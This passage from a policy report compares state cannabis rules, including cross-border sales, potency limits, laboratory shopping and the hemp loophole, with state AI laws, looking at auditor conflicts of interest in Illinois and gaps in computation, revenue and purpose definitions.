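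### Diversion by growers

Oregonians who shopped in Washington took home a few grams each, but a licensed grower with more cannabis than the legal market will buy can ship hundreds of pounds out of state with no sales record.

Oregon's growers have had a strong reason to sell cannabis out of state. The state began with low license fees and no limit on the number of licenses, and federal law bars licensed growers from selling to other states. The Oregon Liquor and Cannabis Commission's *2025 Recreational Marijuana Supply and Demand Legislative Report* (2025) estimates that demand was 71 percent of supply in 2023 and 57 percent in 2024, after a record harvest. The state had stopped issuing new growing licenses years earlier, but existing growers kept planting. By December 2025 the median price had fallen to $3.33 a gram, according to OPB's *Demand for cannabis remains steady in Oregon as production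 hits record* (2026).

The surplus does not measure how much Oregon cannabis left the state, because growers can also store flower, turn it into concentrates that keep longer, or destroy it. Oregon's stocks grew in 2024, so some of the surplus was still in warehouses.

Washington has tried to estimate its surplus, with limited success. According to JLARC's *Cannabis Market Study*, an audit for the state legislature, licensed growers produced two to three times as much cannabis in 2023 as licensed stores sold. Consumers bought roughly 60 to 70 percent of their cannabis from those stores, so total consumption was about 1.4 to 1.7 times legal sales. Even if licensed growers had secretly supplied everything consumers got elsewhere, the surplus would still be between a third and one and a half times legal sales. Growers could have destroyed it, stored it or sent it out of state, and the estimated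 range is too wide to say much about exports. The state's tracking system has been much less useful for studying farms than for studying stores.

#### Oklahoma

Growers who moved to Oklahoma are the clearest case of producers seeking looser rules. The state's medical program had 14,000 licensed businesses at its peak in 2021, according to MJBizDaily's *Oklahoma marijuana industry overrun with “foreign nationals,” cops say* (2025). That was about one business for every 21 of the state's roughly 300,000 patients. The Oklahoma Bureau of Narcotics says that criminal groups from elsewhere in the United States and abroad moved in to exploit the medical law, and that Oklahoma became a source of illegal cannabis for the whole country. Some of these groups used straw owners, who held registrations on paper for someone else.

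The size of this trade is very uncertain. The Frontier, an Oklahoma news outlet, reported on a federal estimate that about 70 million pounds went unaccounted for between March 2024 and March 2025, up from 22 million pounds in 2022–23. An official told the outlet that the increase probably came from more growers filing reports. Seventy million pounds would be about 230 pounds per patient, or ten ounces a day. The Frontier valued that much cannabis at more than $100 billion, while legal cannabis sales nationwide were about $35 billion in 2024. The estimate probably reflects bad reporting as much as smuggling.

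Even so, a medical market of 300,000 people could not have supported that many farms, and police did find illegal ones. Oklahoma reports that 1.7 million plants and 181,000 pounds of processed cannabis have been seized since 2022. If the figure of 70 million pounds missing in a single year were correct, the processed cannabis seized since 2022 would equal about a quarter of one percent of it.

#### What seizures can show

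Seizures are the closest thing to a national record of illegal cannabis. *Cannabis legalization and law enforcement drug seizures* (Fitzgerald, Palamar and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 286,844 seizures from 2010 to 2023 by agencies in a federal program that coordinates drug enforcement. States that legalized adult use had about 45 percent fewer seizures than states with only medical cannabis, after adjusting for other differences. Legalization may have shrunk the illegal market, or police in those states may have turned to other drugs.

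Their design could not show whether legal states were exporting cannabis. If police in a medical-only state seize cannabis from an Oregon truck, the seizure adds to that state's count, which makes the legal state look better by comparison. The number of seizures is also a poor measure of quantity. A truckload and a bag of gummies can each count as one seizure, and Farley and Orchowsky found that one police department might record fifty gummies as fifty units while another recorded their weight.

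No one knows what share of the cannabis that crossed state lines was carried by shoppers and what share was shipped by growers. Illegal shipments are recorded only when police catch them. To estimate the rest, officials would need accurate figures for production, legal sales, waste and stocks in the states that grow the cannabis, and for consumption from all sources in the states that receive it. Even Washington, which has one of the most detailed tracking systems, does not have an accurate production figure.

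### Borders in 2026

Neighboring states that both have legal stores now compete on price. MJBizDaily's *States crack down on cannabis border commerce as others compete* (2026) reports that Connecticut's cannabis sales slipped from $293 million in 2024 to $290 million in 2025, and that lawmakers there were considering a tax cut in April. The head of a Connecticut chain expected the tax change to cut prices by as much as 11 percent. Massachusetts has more stores and lower taxes, and it had just raised the amount that a person may possess. But Connecticut stores made nearly a million more transactions in 2025 than in 2024, so their revenue fell because customers spent less per purchase. Falling prices may explain that even if no customers went to Massachusetts.

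Ohio has its own adult-use stores, but a recent law bans cannabis bought in other states. Michigan has 831 stores to Ohio's 204, and one analysis found that a resident of central Ohio could save nearly $80 on a trip to Michigan after paying for fuel. Illinois and Michigan both have legal stores, but the road between them runs through Indiana, where cannabis is illegal. Indiana police arrested a Chicago man with 241 grams that he had bought at a licensed Michigan store, and he faces a felony charge.

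An arrest like his makes the trip riskier for everyone, but police can stop only a small fraction of the cars. It is too early to tell whether Ohio's ban has stopped many shoppers from making the trip.

### Distance, price and what is available at home

Across these borders, three things explain most of the difference in how much people bought next door.

**Distance.** The opening of Oregon's stores had no visible effect on Washington stores more than about 20 miles from the border. Some of the Oregonians who had shopped in Washington may still have lived far from the border, because shoppers usually stopped at the first stores they came to. Boise residents, for example, drove 84 miles to Huntington, Oregon, because no Oregon store was closer.

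**The price gap.** When Missouri's adult-use stores opened in February 2023, the state taxed cannabis at 6 percent, while taxes in Illinois exceeded 30 percent. Jushi, a company with two Illinois stores near the Missouri border, said its Illinois sales were down 40 percent that spring from a year earlier. Illinois residents already had legal stores, so they most likely went to Missouri for the lower prices.

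**Local alternatives.** Before Oregon's stores opened, many Oregonians could already get cannabis through the medical program, which required a card costing about $200, or from home growers and illegal sellers. Washington's stores sold about 0.3 grams per resident a month along the Oregon border and 0.9 grams along the Idaho border, though survey data showed only 20 percent more cannabis use on Washington's Idaho side. Product selection also mattered. When Oregon's stores opened, they could not yet sell edibles or concentrates to adults without a medical card, and Washington's border stores lost only 10 percent of their revenue from edibles and 16 percent from concentrates.

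Distance hardly matters to chatbot users with a VPN, and subscription prices are usually the same in every state, so local alternatives are the best remaining guide to access leakage. A New York teenager who uses a chatbot for homework will notice little difference in January and has no reason to pay for a VPN, but a teenager whose companion chatbot stops mentioning what she told it the day before has more reason to get one.

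## What happened when each state wrote its own potency, packaging and testing rules?

A cannabis gummy that counts as one serving in Colorado would count as two in Vermont. The Food and Drug Administration does not regulate state-licensed cannabis, so each state has written its own limits on THC, the main intoxicating compound in the plant, and its own packaging and testing rules. Differences in potency limits sent some consumers across state lines and put pressure on the stricter states to loosen theirs. Testing failed in similar ways in several states because growers choose and pay the laboratories that test their cannabis. Similarly, Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their auditors.

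### Potency limits

Vermont has some of the tightest limits. The Vermont Cannabis Control Board's *Guidance on Product Labeling & Product Registration* (2024) gives a maximum of 30 percent THC for flower (the dried buds that people smoke) and 60 percent for concentrates such as wax. Concentrates in sealed vape cartridges may exceed 60 percent.

| State | Limit for flower | Limit for concentrates | Largest serving in an edible |
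|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont | 30% | 60%, except sealed vape cartridges | 5 mg |
| Connecticut | 35% | None since October 2026 | 5 mg |
| Massachusetts | None | None | 5 mg |
| Colorado | None | None | 10 mg |
| Washington | None | None | 10 mg |

These limits exclude products that are ordinary elsewhere. In *Commercial cannabis product testing* (Limbacher, Godbole and colleagues, 2026), ten concentrates collected from Colorado users had a median labeled THC content of 74 percent. A Vermont store could sell a concentrate that strong only in a vape cartridge. The limits on flower matter less because the plant reaches only about 30 to 35 percent THC, according to the 2026 review *International Policy Approaches for Higher THC Cannabis Products*.

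Connecticut loosened its rules in 2026, and the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026) lists competition with neighboring states as one aim of the bill. House Majority Leader Jason Rojas testified that prices were often higher in Connecticut than in Massachusetts and that the state lost revenue when residents shopped elsewhere. An anonymous veteran described a ten-hour round trip to Maine to buy a THC concentrate for medical use.

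In April the legislature voted to remove the limits on both flower and concentrates. The bill passed the Senate 18–17, and only with a promise that a second bill would restore the limit on flower (Otte 2026, *CT lawmakers reinstate cap on THC in cannabis flower after pushback*). Lawmakers did restore that limit, which Rojas said would cause the industry little trouble because it was so close to what the plant can produce. They left concentrates, the kind of product the veteran drove to Maine for, without a limit.

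That is some evidence of a race to the bottom, but legislators did not loosen every rule. They reversed a plan to relax packaging rules and required a psychosis warning on flower and concentrates above 30 percent THC, according to *Market-Moving Changes for CT Cannabis Ahead* (Westby, 2026).

Vermont has resisted similar pressure for longer. In 2022 a state senator warned that Vermonters might buy concentrates in New York and Massachusetts, which had no limits. The chair of Vermont's cannabis regulator called the limit "a gift to the illicit market," Cannabis Business Times reported. Early drafts of Vermont's 2026 cannabis law would have raised the THC limits, but legislators removed those provisions, according to Gravel & Shea's *State House Alert Major Changes to Cannabis Regulations in Vermont* (2026). They did double the purchase limit per transaction to two ounces, two months after Massachusetts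 doubled its possession limit to the same amount.

### Packages and warning symbols

Vermont requires opaque, child-resistant packages for edibles and concentrates, and bans plastic packaging apart from parts such as seals. Connecticut requires each package to be a single color, and packaging for edibles to be black and white. Washington requires a "Not for Kids" symbol with a poison-control number, a yellow diamond with a cannabis leaf, and a warning that the product is "Unlawful outside Washington State," according to *A Qualitative Study of How Teens in Washington State Make Sense of* cannabis labels. A company could not sell gummies in a brightly colored plastic pouch in either Vermont or Connecticut.

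A common warning symbol would cost a state almost nothing and would be the easiest thing for states to agree on, but many still have their own. ASTM International's *Proposed Cannabis Specification Establishes Symbol for THC Content* found nearly as many symbols as places with legal cannabis. ASTM, which writes voluntary technical standards, then approved a shared symbol. Adoption has been modest. Montana adopted the symbol in January 2022, and six more states have since built it into their own, according to *Why a Universal Symbol for Cannabis?*, published by D4DPR, a doctors' group that promotes the symbol.

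Differences in serving size between states can lead travelers to take more than they intend. A 100 mg package of gummies holds at least twenty servings in Vermont and can hold ten in Colorado, so a Vermonter who eats one gummy as usual in Colorado may get twice the usual dose. The milligram figure on the label may not prevent the mistake. Focus groups in Colorado and Washington in 2016 had difficulty interpreting doses in milligrams, according to the review *Cannabis Legalization and Acute Harm From High Potency Cannabis Products*. Nobody seems to have measured how often travelers take too much for this reason.

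Firms that operate in several states have to design a separate label for each. But the federal ban on interstate shipping already forces them to grow, process and package cannabis in every state where they sell it, so the differing rules add paperwork and design work but don't require extra factories. That could change, because Vermont's 2026 law lets the governor make cannabis trade agreements with other states if federal policy allows (Lange 2026, *Vermont Governor Signs Cannabis Bill to Double Purchase Limits*). Under such an agreement, a Colorado company would need to make a 5 mg version of its gummies to ship them to Vermont.

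Unlike a cannabis company, an AI company can already sell one version of its product nationwide, so the lack of common cannabis packaging is weak evidence about whether AI products will converge.

### Laboratory shopping

States rely on licensed private laboratories to measure THC and check for contaminants. *A Coordinated Approach to Cannabis Policy and Product Safety*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that producers pay these labs and can choose among them. Flower with more THC sells for more, and many stores in Washington and Nevada have been unwilling to buy flower with less than 20 percent THC. A grower whose flower tests at 19 percent therefore has a reason to try another lab, and the first lab has a reason to report 20 percent.

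Labs can inflate THC results without inventing them. THC varies from bud to bud, and states allow different methods of preparing and measuring samples, so a lab can make a series of defensible choices that all raise the reported THC. C&EN's *Shopping for cannabis testing labs* (2024) found some lab shopping in every state with a legal market.

Lab shopping usually takes place within one state, because samples can't legally cross state lines. Every lab a grower can choose is subject to the same legal rule, and the grower looks for one that applies it more loosely.

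#### The jump at 20 percent

Zoorob (2021), in *The frequency distribution of reported THC concentrations of legal cannabis flower products*, looked for signs of this in test results from Nevada and Washington. Nothing biological happens at 20 percent THC, so about as many samples should test just above it as just below. Zoorob used the McCrary test, which estimates how much the number of results jumps at a threshold. He reported the jumps as differences in logarithms, which understate the larger ones when read as percentages, so the last column converts them.

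| Test results | Samples | Jump in logarithms | Extra results just above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, all labs | 55,523 | 0.43 | 54% |
| Washington, all labs | 142,847 | 0.17 | 19% |
| Washington's largest lab | 39,981 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Two Washington labs that were suspended | 35,170 | 0.47 | 60% |
| Growers who used both: largest lab | 21,964 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Growers who used both: suspended labs | 29,336 | 0.52 | 68% |

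The last two rows are the most informative because they cover the same growers. Their results showed a jump at 20 percent when they used the suspended labs and almost none when they used the largest lab. If growers had been breeding or selecting plants to land just above 20 percent, the jump should have appeared in both rows. Even if growers sent their strongest flower to particular labs, that would raise results generally, not create a jump at exactly 20 percent.

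The test cannot prove that any lab falsified a result, but Washington had suspended the two labs for testing irregularities, which also suggests falsification. *The Cannabinoid Content of Legal Cannabis in Washington State Varies Systematically* (Jikomes and Zoorob, 2018), an earlier study, also found that differences between Washington labs remained after adjusting for grower, strain and testing date.

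Lenient labs did not take over the market, however. Washington's largest lab showed no sign of inflating results at 20 percent and still ran more tests than the two suspended labs combined. Some growers evidently cared about things other than the highest result, such as price, speed or the risk of trouble with the state.

#### What was in the package

In *Uncomfortably high*, Schwabe, Johnson and colleagues (2023) checked THC labels by having one independent lab test 23 samples of flower bought from 10 Colorado stores. The samples averaged 15.0 percent THC. Many labels gave a range, and the labeled figures averaged 20.3 percent at the low end and 24.1 percent at the high end. Sixteen samples were more than 15 percent below the lowest figure on their labels.

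The sample was small and chosen partly for convenience, but Limbacher and colleagues got a similar result from 35 flower samples that volunteers bought from Colorado stores and donated in 2023 and 2024. The median label listed 23.1 percent THC, and the median test found 18.1 percent. For concentrates, the medians were much closer, at 74.3 percent on the label and 72.6 percent in the test. Colorado lets a label be off by 15 percent either way, while California allows 10 percent, so the same label can be legal in Colorado and illegal in California.

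Lab shopping is only one possible explanation for the inflated labels. Buds near the top of a plant can differ in THC from those lower down, and Schwabe and colleagues say that Colorado barely enforced its rules on which buds growers submit for testing. A grower could therefore get an inflated label from an honest lab by sending it only the most potent buds. THC also breaks down in storage, so some packages may have matched their labels when they left the farm.

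Canadian labels also often overstate THC. *Comparative analysis of metals, pesticides, mycotoxins, microbial contaminants and THC potency* found that 24 of 50 legal flower samples in Canada contained less than 80 percent of the THC on their labels. Canada regulates cannabis nationally, so replacing the American states' separate rules with a single national set would probably not fix the labels by itself.

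### Enforcement and reference laboratories

Some states have opened reference laboratories, which let regulators check private labs' work by retesting products. In 2024 California revoked a private lab's permit after state-run labs found a harmful pesticide in cannabis the lab had cleared for sale. But more than half of the country's biggest markets had no reference lab, according to MJBizDaily's *Major marijuana markets still lacking controls for suspicious lab results* (2024). C&EN reported that many reference labs were slow to start operating, and that some private labs had tired of waiting and sued competitors they accused of faking results.

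The California case shows that state retesting can catch a bad lab, but there is little evidence on whether it makes the remaining labs more accurate. Finding out would take a study of the same market before and after a reform, perhaps using Zoorob's test, which needs only the results that states already collect. When Zoorob asked other states with legal cannabis for their data, none provided usable records.

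*Cannabis Policy Impacts Public Health and Health Equity* (2024), a National Academies report commissioned by two federal health agencies, concluded that differences between state rules limit efforts to prevent harmful use. States vary widely in how they control quality and which contaminants they test for. The report attributed part of the problem to the federal government, which had given states little public health guidance, and part to industry lobbying, which helped defeat THC limits in Washington State.

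Its remedies would leave the states in charge. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would develop best practices, and associations of governors and legislators would turn them into model laws. State regulators would adopt quality and testing standards from the U.S. Pharmacopeia, a nonprofit that sets standards for medicines. A shared testing method would leave labs less room to choose one that produces the results growers want, but growers would still choose and pay the lab.

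### New York City's audits of hiring software

AI audits raise the same question of who picks the examiner. The best-documented American example is the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the city began enforcing in July 2023. An employer that uses automated software to screen people for jobs in the city must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the software. Fines start at $500, according to Langley's *NYC Local Law 144* (2026).

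*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors can also leave out some historical data if they disclose the choice. They have at least as much discretion as a cannabis lab, so one might expect employers to shop for lenient auditors.

Most seem not to have needed to. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices to candidates. The low numbers don't prove that the others broke the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders can't distinguish an employer that decides its software falls outside the law from one that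 ignores the law, because neither publishes anything.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law and called it "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one that might be breaking the law, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations at the same companies. City officials struggled most when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, but there are no figures yet on whether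 more employers now comply.

Cannabis growers can't avoid testing so easily. In Vermont, for example, stores may sell only state-registered products, and applications for registration must include test results. Growers who want a flattering result therefore have to find a lab that will provide one. If New York City made employers file an audit before using hiring software, more would comply, and lenient auditors would probably become more attractive.

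### Will Illinois repeat the laboratories' conflict of interest?

Large frontier developers cannot plausibly claim that the Illinois audit duty, which begins in 2028, doesn't apply to them, because the act covers only a few well-known companies. Cannabis testing is therefore a better guide to the Illinois duty than the New York City law is.

The act's ban on fees that depend on the findings does not remove the conflict of interest. A cannabis lab can charge the same fee whether it reports 19 or 21 percent THC and still lose the client for reporting the lower number. Similarly, an AI auditor that reports violations will be paid for that year's audit but may not be hired for the next. Because there are so few developers to work for, an auditor that loses one could lose a large part of its business.

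Developers will have a strong reason to want a lenient auditor, because an audit that finds violations gives the attorney general a starting point for a lawsuit. Chatbot users, however, are unlikely to pay more for a better audit the way cannabis buyers pay for more THC. A vague safety framework would also make the audit easier to pass.

Illinois will publish more about AI audits than cannabis regulators usually publish about lab tests. The lead auditor must sign a report that describes the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest among the audit staff, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Cannabis lab reports often leave out methods and raw data. Outsiders may be able to notice if one AI auditor clears every client after a brief review, though developers can redact parts of the published report.

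State officials will have a harder time checking an AI auditor than California had checking its cannabis lab. California could buy the product and test it again. In Illinois, the AI developer sends the state a redacted copy of the audit report, and most of the evidence behind it stays inside the company. Testing the released model would not show whether staff followed their internal procedures.

The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated expertise in frontier AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). No established credential certifies that expertise. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, has objected that AI auditing has no standard method and no credentialed profession, Tech Jacks Solutions reports. The group's members have an interest in avoiding audits, but the objection is largely right.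 The closest thing to a credential is ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard for organizations that certify companies' AI management systems. It covers how companies manage their AI work in general and doesn't establish that an auditor can judge whether a developer has assessed a model's ability to help with a biological weapon.

Accreditation would help exclude incompetent auditors, but it may do little about lenient ones. Washington and Nevada both required some form of accreditation for cannabis labs, and the number of reported THC results still jumped at 20 percent.

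Developers also have a wider choice of auditors than growers have of labs, because an auditor in another state or country can review their documents. People in California and New York will be able to read the published Illinois reports, and a lenient audit could falsely reassure them about a model they use.

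## How did a loose definition of hemp get around strict cannabis laws?

State potency limits and testing rules apply only to products that the law treats as marijuana. Since 2018, companies have sold intoxicating gummies, drinks and vapes outside those rules by making them from hemp, which is the same plant as marijuana but in a different legal category. Congress has since rewritten the definition of hemp that allowed this. As of December 6, 2026, most of the new definition is due to take effect on December 11.

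### The 2018 test

The 2018 Farm Bill took hemp off the federal list of controlled drugs. It defined hemp as the cannabis plant, or anything made from it, with no more than 0.3 percent delta-9 THC by dry weight. Delta-9 is the main intoxicating form of THC. Senator Mitch McConnell of Kentucky had pushed for the change to give farmers a new crop, according to ABC News' *$28B hemp THC industry fights to save itself from looming federal ban* (2026).

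The limit makes sense for a plant, but manufacturers can get around it by adding THC extract to something much heavier than a gram of flower, because the limit is a percentage of weight. A gram of dried flower at the limit holds 3 mg of delta-9 THC, so a person would have to smoke more than three grams to get one 10 mg Colorado serving. A 4-gram gummy at the same limit holds 12 mg (0.3 percent of 4,000 mg).

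| Product | Most delta-9 THC under the 2018 test | Most total THC from December 11, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One 4-gram gummy | 12 mg | 0.4 mg |
| Package of twenty such gummies | 240 mg | 0.4 mg |
| 355-gram can of drink | 1,065 mg | 0.4 mg |

The figure for the drink includes the weight of the water. A literal dry-weight test would exclude it, so a soda with 40 grams of sugar could contain about 120 mg of THC and a sugar-free seltzer almost none. Even 120 mg is twelve Colorado servings. The Baker Institute's *Mapping Hemp Products' Legal Status Across US States* notes that hemp products in places with few regulations are often stronger than many recreational marijuana markets allow.

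### Delta-8 and THCA

Manufacturers also found they could make intoxicating products that contain very little delta-9 THC. Delta-8 THC has the same atoms as delta-9, arranged slightly differently, and the 2018 limit did not cover it. Hemp contains only small amounts of delta-8, so producers extract CBD, a nonintoxicating compound in hemp, and chemically convert it. They then put the delta-8 in vape oil and candy, as The Seattle Medium's *Lawmakers for stopping hemp-derived THC in Washington state* describes.

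The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) argued that the hemp exception covered only compounds that occur naturally in the plant, which would have excluded THC-O, a wholly synthetic relative of THC. One federal appeals court rejected this argument and held that THC-O counted as hemp, as another already had for delta-8, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Federal Definition of Hemp* (2025).

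THCA flower required no chemical conversion. Most of the THC in raw cannabis is in the form of THCA, an acid that turns into delta-9 THC when smoked. Flower with 20 percent THCA and 0.2 percent delta-9 therefore passed the 2018 test before it was heated. THCA loses about 12 percent of its weight when heated, so a gram of that flower yields about 175 mg of delta-9 THC, roughly as much as a gram of strong flower from a licensed Colorado store. ABC News reports that some businesses sold marijuana on the theory that this made it legal hemp.

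### How the products reached strict states

Hemp, unlike licensed cannabis, can legally cross state lines, so its sellers could use ordinary distributors and the mail. Their products appeared in convenience stores, gas stations and smoke shops and on retail websites, according to the Legislative Analysis and Public Policy Association's *Hemp Loophole Fact Sheet* (2025). Shoppers in states that banned marijuana no longer had to drive to another state. North Carolina has not legalized medical or recreational marijuana, yet a company in Clayton makes many edibles that are stronger than those sold in states that have legalized the drug.

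Survey figures are consistent with hemp replacing legal cannabis in states that didn't allow it. In 2023, about 18 percent of people in states that banned all cannabis had ever used delta-8, compared with 13 percent in medical-only states and 9 percent where adult use was legal, according to the Washington State Liquor and Cannabis Board's *Intoxicating Hemp Products* (2026). The states differ in other ways, so the gap is only suggestive.

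In states with licensed stores, hemp undercut businesses that paid cannabis taxes and followed cannabis rules. Washington's regulator barred synthetic THC from licensed products in 2021 because it feared that a cheap ingredient made from out-of-state hemp would bankrupt many licensed growers, according to OPB's *Washington lawmakers urge halt to hemp-derived THC in state* (2022). In 2023 the state banned intoxicating hemp products outside licensed cannabis stores, but two years later people in Washington could still order them online. Officials can deal easily with a local shop, but remote sellers take far more time, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Hemp-derived THC products restricted, still being sold in Washington* (2025).

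The strict states also gave up business. Washington had 220 licensed hemp growers around 2020 and 42 in 2025, according to PBS News' *What to know about the looming federal ban on THC-infused drinks*. A slump in the CBD market may explain part of the decline. Colorado limited hemp products early, and entrepreneurs there complained that the law shut them out of a growing national market while Minnesota and Texas adopted looser rules, Westword reported.

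That market had become much larger than the one Congress meant to create. CSG Midwest's *Farm bill loophole has led to a booming industry for hemp-derived products* (2026) cites an estimate of $21 billion in intoxicating hemp sales, while American farms produced hemp worth $445 million in 2024. The first figure is retail sales and the second is the value of the crop, so the ratio of 47 to 1 overstates the difference, but the intoxicating hemp market is still much larger.

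### What the courts let states ban

Hemp companies argued that the 2018 law protected their products from state bans. They won at first in Arkansas, where a federal judge blocked a 2023 law against most intoxicating hemp products. The Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for Arkansas and six other states, reversed that decision on June 24, 2025. Judge Jonathan Kobes (2025) wrote for the court that Congress had not set out to "coercively mandate nationwide legality" (quoted in Cannabis Business Times, *Circuit court ruling for Arkansas renders Texas governor's hemp veto argument moot*). Removing a federal ban lets a state legalize hemp but does not require it to. The Fourth and Seventh Circuits had already sided with states (Naeem, 2025, *Federal Circuit Court Confirms States' Authority to Regulate Hemp-Derived Cannabinoids*).

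The 2018 law forbids states to block shipments of hemp through their territory. Arkansas could prosecute a shop in Little Rock for selling delta-8 gummies, but it had to let a truck carry the same gummies from Tennessee to Texas. So its law exempted "continuous transportation through Arkansas," according to *BioGen v Sanders* (2023), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas.

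States had the power to ban these products, at least as those courts read the law, but they lacked certainty about that power and a practical way to reach sellers elsewhere. Texas's governor vetoed a ban on hemp THC just before the Eighth Circuit ruled, partly because of doubts about whether federal law allowed it. In October 2025, 39 state attorneys general asked Congress to clarify the definition of hemp, according to The Food Institute's *Hemp-derived THC drinks*. Their request is good evidence that banning sales at home was not enough for many states.

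### Congress changes the definition

McConnell inserted the fix into the law that ended the government shutdown on November 12, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Implications for Agricultural Policy* (2026) sets out the new terms, and most of them close a particular route:

- The 0.3 percent limit applies to total THC, including THCA, which ends the trade in THCA flower as hemp.
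- Products may not contain cannabinoids that the plant cannot make, such as THC-O.
- Products may not contain natural cannabinoids that someone manufactured outside the plant, which covers delta-8 made from CBD.
- A finished product may hold no more than 0.4 mg of THC per container, however heavy it is. The cap also counts other cannabinoids with similar effects, or that sellers market as having them.

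The last rule is the biggest change. A single 5 mg gummy contains more than twelve times the cap, and a company can't get around it by making the gummy heavier. The phrase about similar effects also covers compounds that no one has sold yet. But it depends on a decision by the health secretary and on lists of cannabinoids that the Food and Drug Administration had to publish by February 2026 and still had not published in August.

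The ban on cannabinoids that the plant can't make took effect on November 12, 2026. It covers THC-O and HHC, both synthetic relatives of THC, according to NORML's *Federal Ban on Non-Organic Hemp Cannabinoids Takes Effect* (2026). The rest of the hemp ban was due to start the same day, but a stopgap spending law that President Trump signed on September 2 postponed it to December 11, when government funding runs out (Hasse 2026, in *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban*). House Republicans had split over the delay, and Representative Andy Harris of Maryland had signaled that he would fight it, according to Roll Call's *Stopgap funding bill's hemp troubles aren't over* (2026).

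Hemp companies want Congress to use the next spending bill to replace the ban with regulation. Senators Tim Sheehy, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Hemp Guardrails Act on November 17. As introduced, it would raise the THC threshold to 1 percent, set a minimum age of 21, require outside testing and let states set stricter rules (Reed 2026, *THC ban takes effect in days*). The senators have since rewritten much of it (Angell 2026, *Bipartisan Senators Revise Hemp Bill With New Regulations*). The White House has asked Congress to keep certain hemp products legal, while 14 Republican senators urged Trump to let the ban start. Some of the ban's leading supporters have since suggested exceptions for groups such as veterans and older people (Angell 2026, *Anti-Hemp GOP Senators Float 'Carveouts' For Veterans And Seniors*). On December 5 the ban was still on schedule unless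 Congress intervened (Snider 2026, *THC gummies and drinks are days away from a federal ban*).

### Where sales may continue

The federal change does not repeal state laws that allow hemp products. García (2026, *Washington Is About to Ban Most Hemp THC*) counted 16 states where hemp THC will stay legal under state law, most of them without legal marijuana. Minnesota's cannabis regulator has confirmed that the state will let sales continue (DeLong 2026, *Minnesota Will Allow Continued Hemp THC Product Sales*), though its director expected fewer retailers to take part. Other states started their own bans before the federal ban takes effect (Morris 2026, *Some states get a head start on upcoming federal hemp ban*).

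Sellers in the 16 states would then be much like licensed marijuana stores, legal under state law but illegal under federal law, and how long they last will depend largely on federal enforcement. They would also lose the 2018 law's protection for hemp shipments, which made hemp such an effective way around state bans. A 5 mg gummy will no longer count as hemp, so a company that mails one from Minnesota to Wisconsin will be shipping marijuana across a state line.

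### Definitions in AI laws

The 2018 test failed because it measured the share of one molecule, while most lawmakers cared whether a product would get someone high. State AI laws also use indirect measures. The frontier acts in California, New York and Illinois use training computation to estimate how capable a model is and revenue to estimate how much regulation a company can afford. Chatbot and hiring laws mostly depend on what a product is for.

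Gaps in these definitions would do less damage than the hemp gap in one respect, because the hemp definition was federal and helped sellers everywhere. No federal statute makes a class of AI models legal to offer nationwide, so a gap in New York's definition weakens only New York's law. But the three frontier acts have nearly identical definitions, so a way around one would probably work for all three.

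#### Computation

The easiest way to get a strong model below the threshold of 10^26 operations is distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. If a company trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations and uses its answers to train a small one with 2 × 10^25, the small model is at a fifth of the threshold, though much of its ability comes from the large one. California's definition does not mention the computation used to produce training data, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines for the European Union's AI law count computation used to generate synthetic data.

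In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek showed how well distillation works. It trained six smaller models, built on models from Alibaba and Meta, on about 800,000 examples prepared with its large R1 model. The smaller models gained much of R1's reasoning ability. DeepSeek wanted models that were cheap to run, and none of the three state acts was in force yet, so the example shows that distillation is practical but not that anyone uses it to avoid regulation.

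Distillation would help some companies more than others. The company in the example above has still trained a frontier model, so the state would require a safety framework from it if its revenue is over $500 million, even if it never releases the large model. It might avoid the transparency report required when a company releases a frontier model. A company that distills someone else's model might never come under the act at all. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

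Fine-tuning, further training that adapts an existing model, leaves a similar gap. A developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting its own training into a first run and a later fine-tune, because the acts add the two together. But California treats a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself used enough computation. A startup that downloads a frontier open-weight model and uses a tiny amount of computation to remove its safeguards would not count as a frontier developer, even though it may have made the model more dangerous.

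#### Revenue

The acts count the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, so a developer can't get under the revenue threshold by moving its models into a subsidiary. But they don't count the revenue of a partner that isn't under common control. If customers pay a cloud company $900 million for access to a developer's model and the cloud company keeps half, the developer may record only $450 million, which is under the threshold. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a developer that earned $100 million in 2026 and earns $2 billion in 2027 won't count as large until January 2028.

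The best-known companies have little reason to try any of this, because their revenue is many times the threshold and complying would cost them much less than losing customers by shrinking. A company with revenue of about $500 million has the strongest incentive, because it could postpone a deal until January and avoid the framework, the audit and any risk of a fine for a year.

#### Purpose

Definitions based on purpose are the easiest to get around, because changing a label takes less work than retraining a model. Most companion-chatbot laws exempt game characters, but a company that turned its companion into one to use the exemption would also have to limit what the character talks about, so the change might make the product safer. Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company that faced lawsuits over harm to teenagers, made a similar change in November 2025, when it replaced open-ended chats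 for users under 18 with interactive stories. The lawsuits and public criticism explain this change better than any state's definition does.

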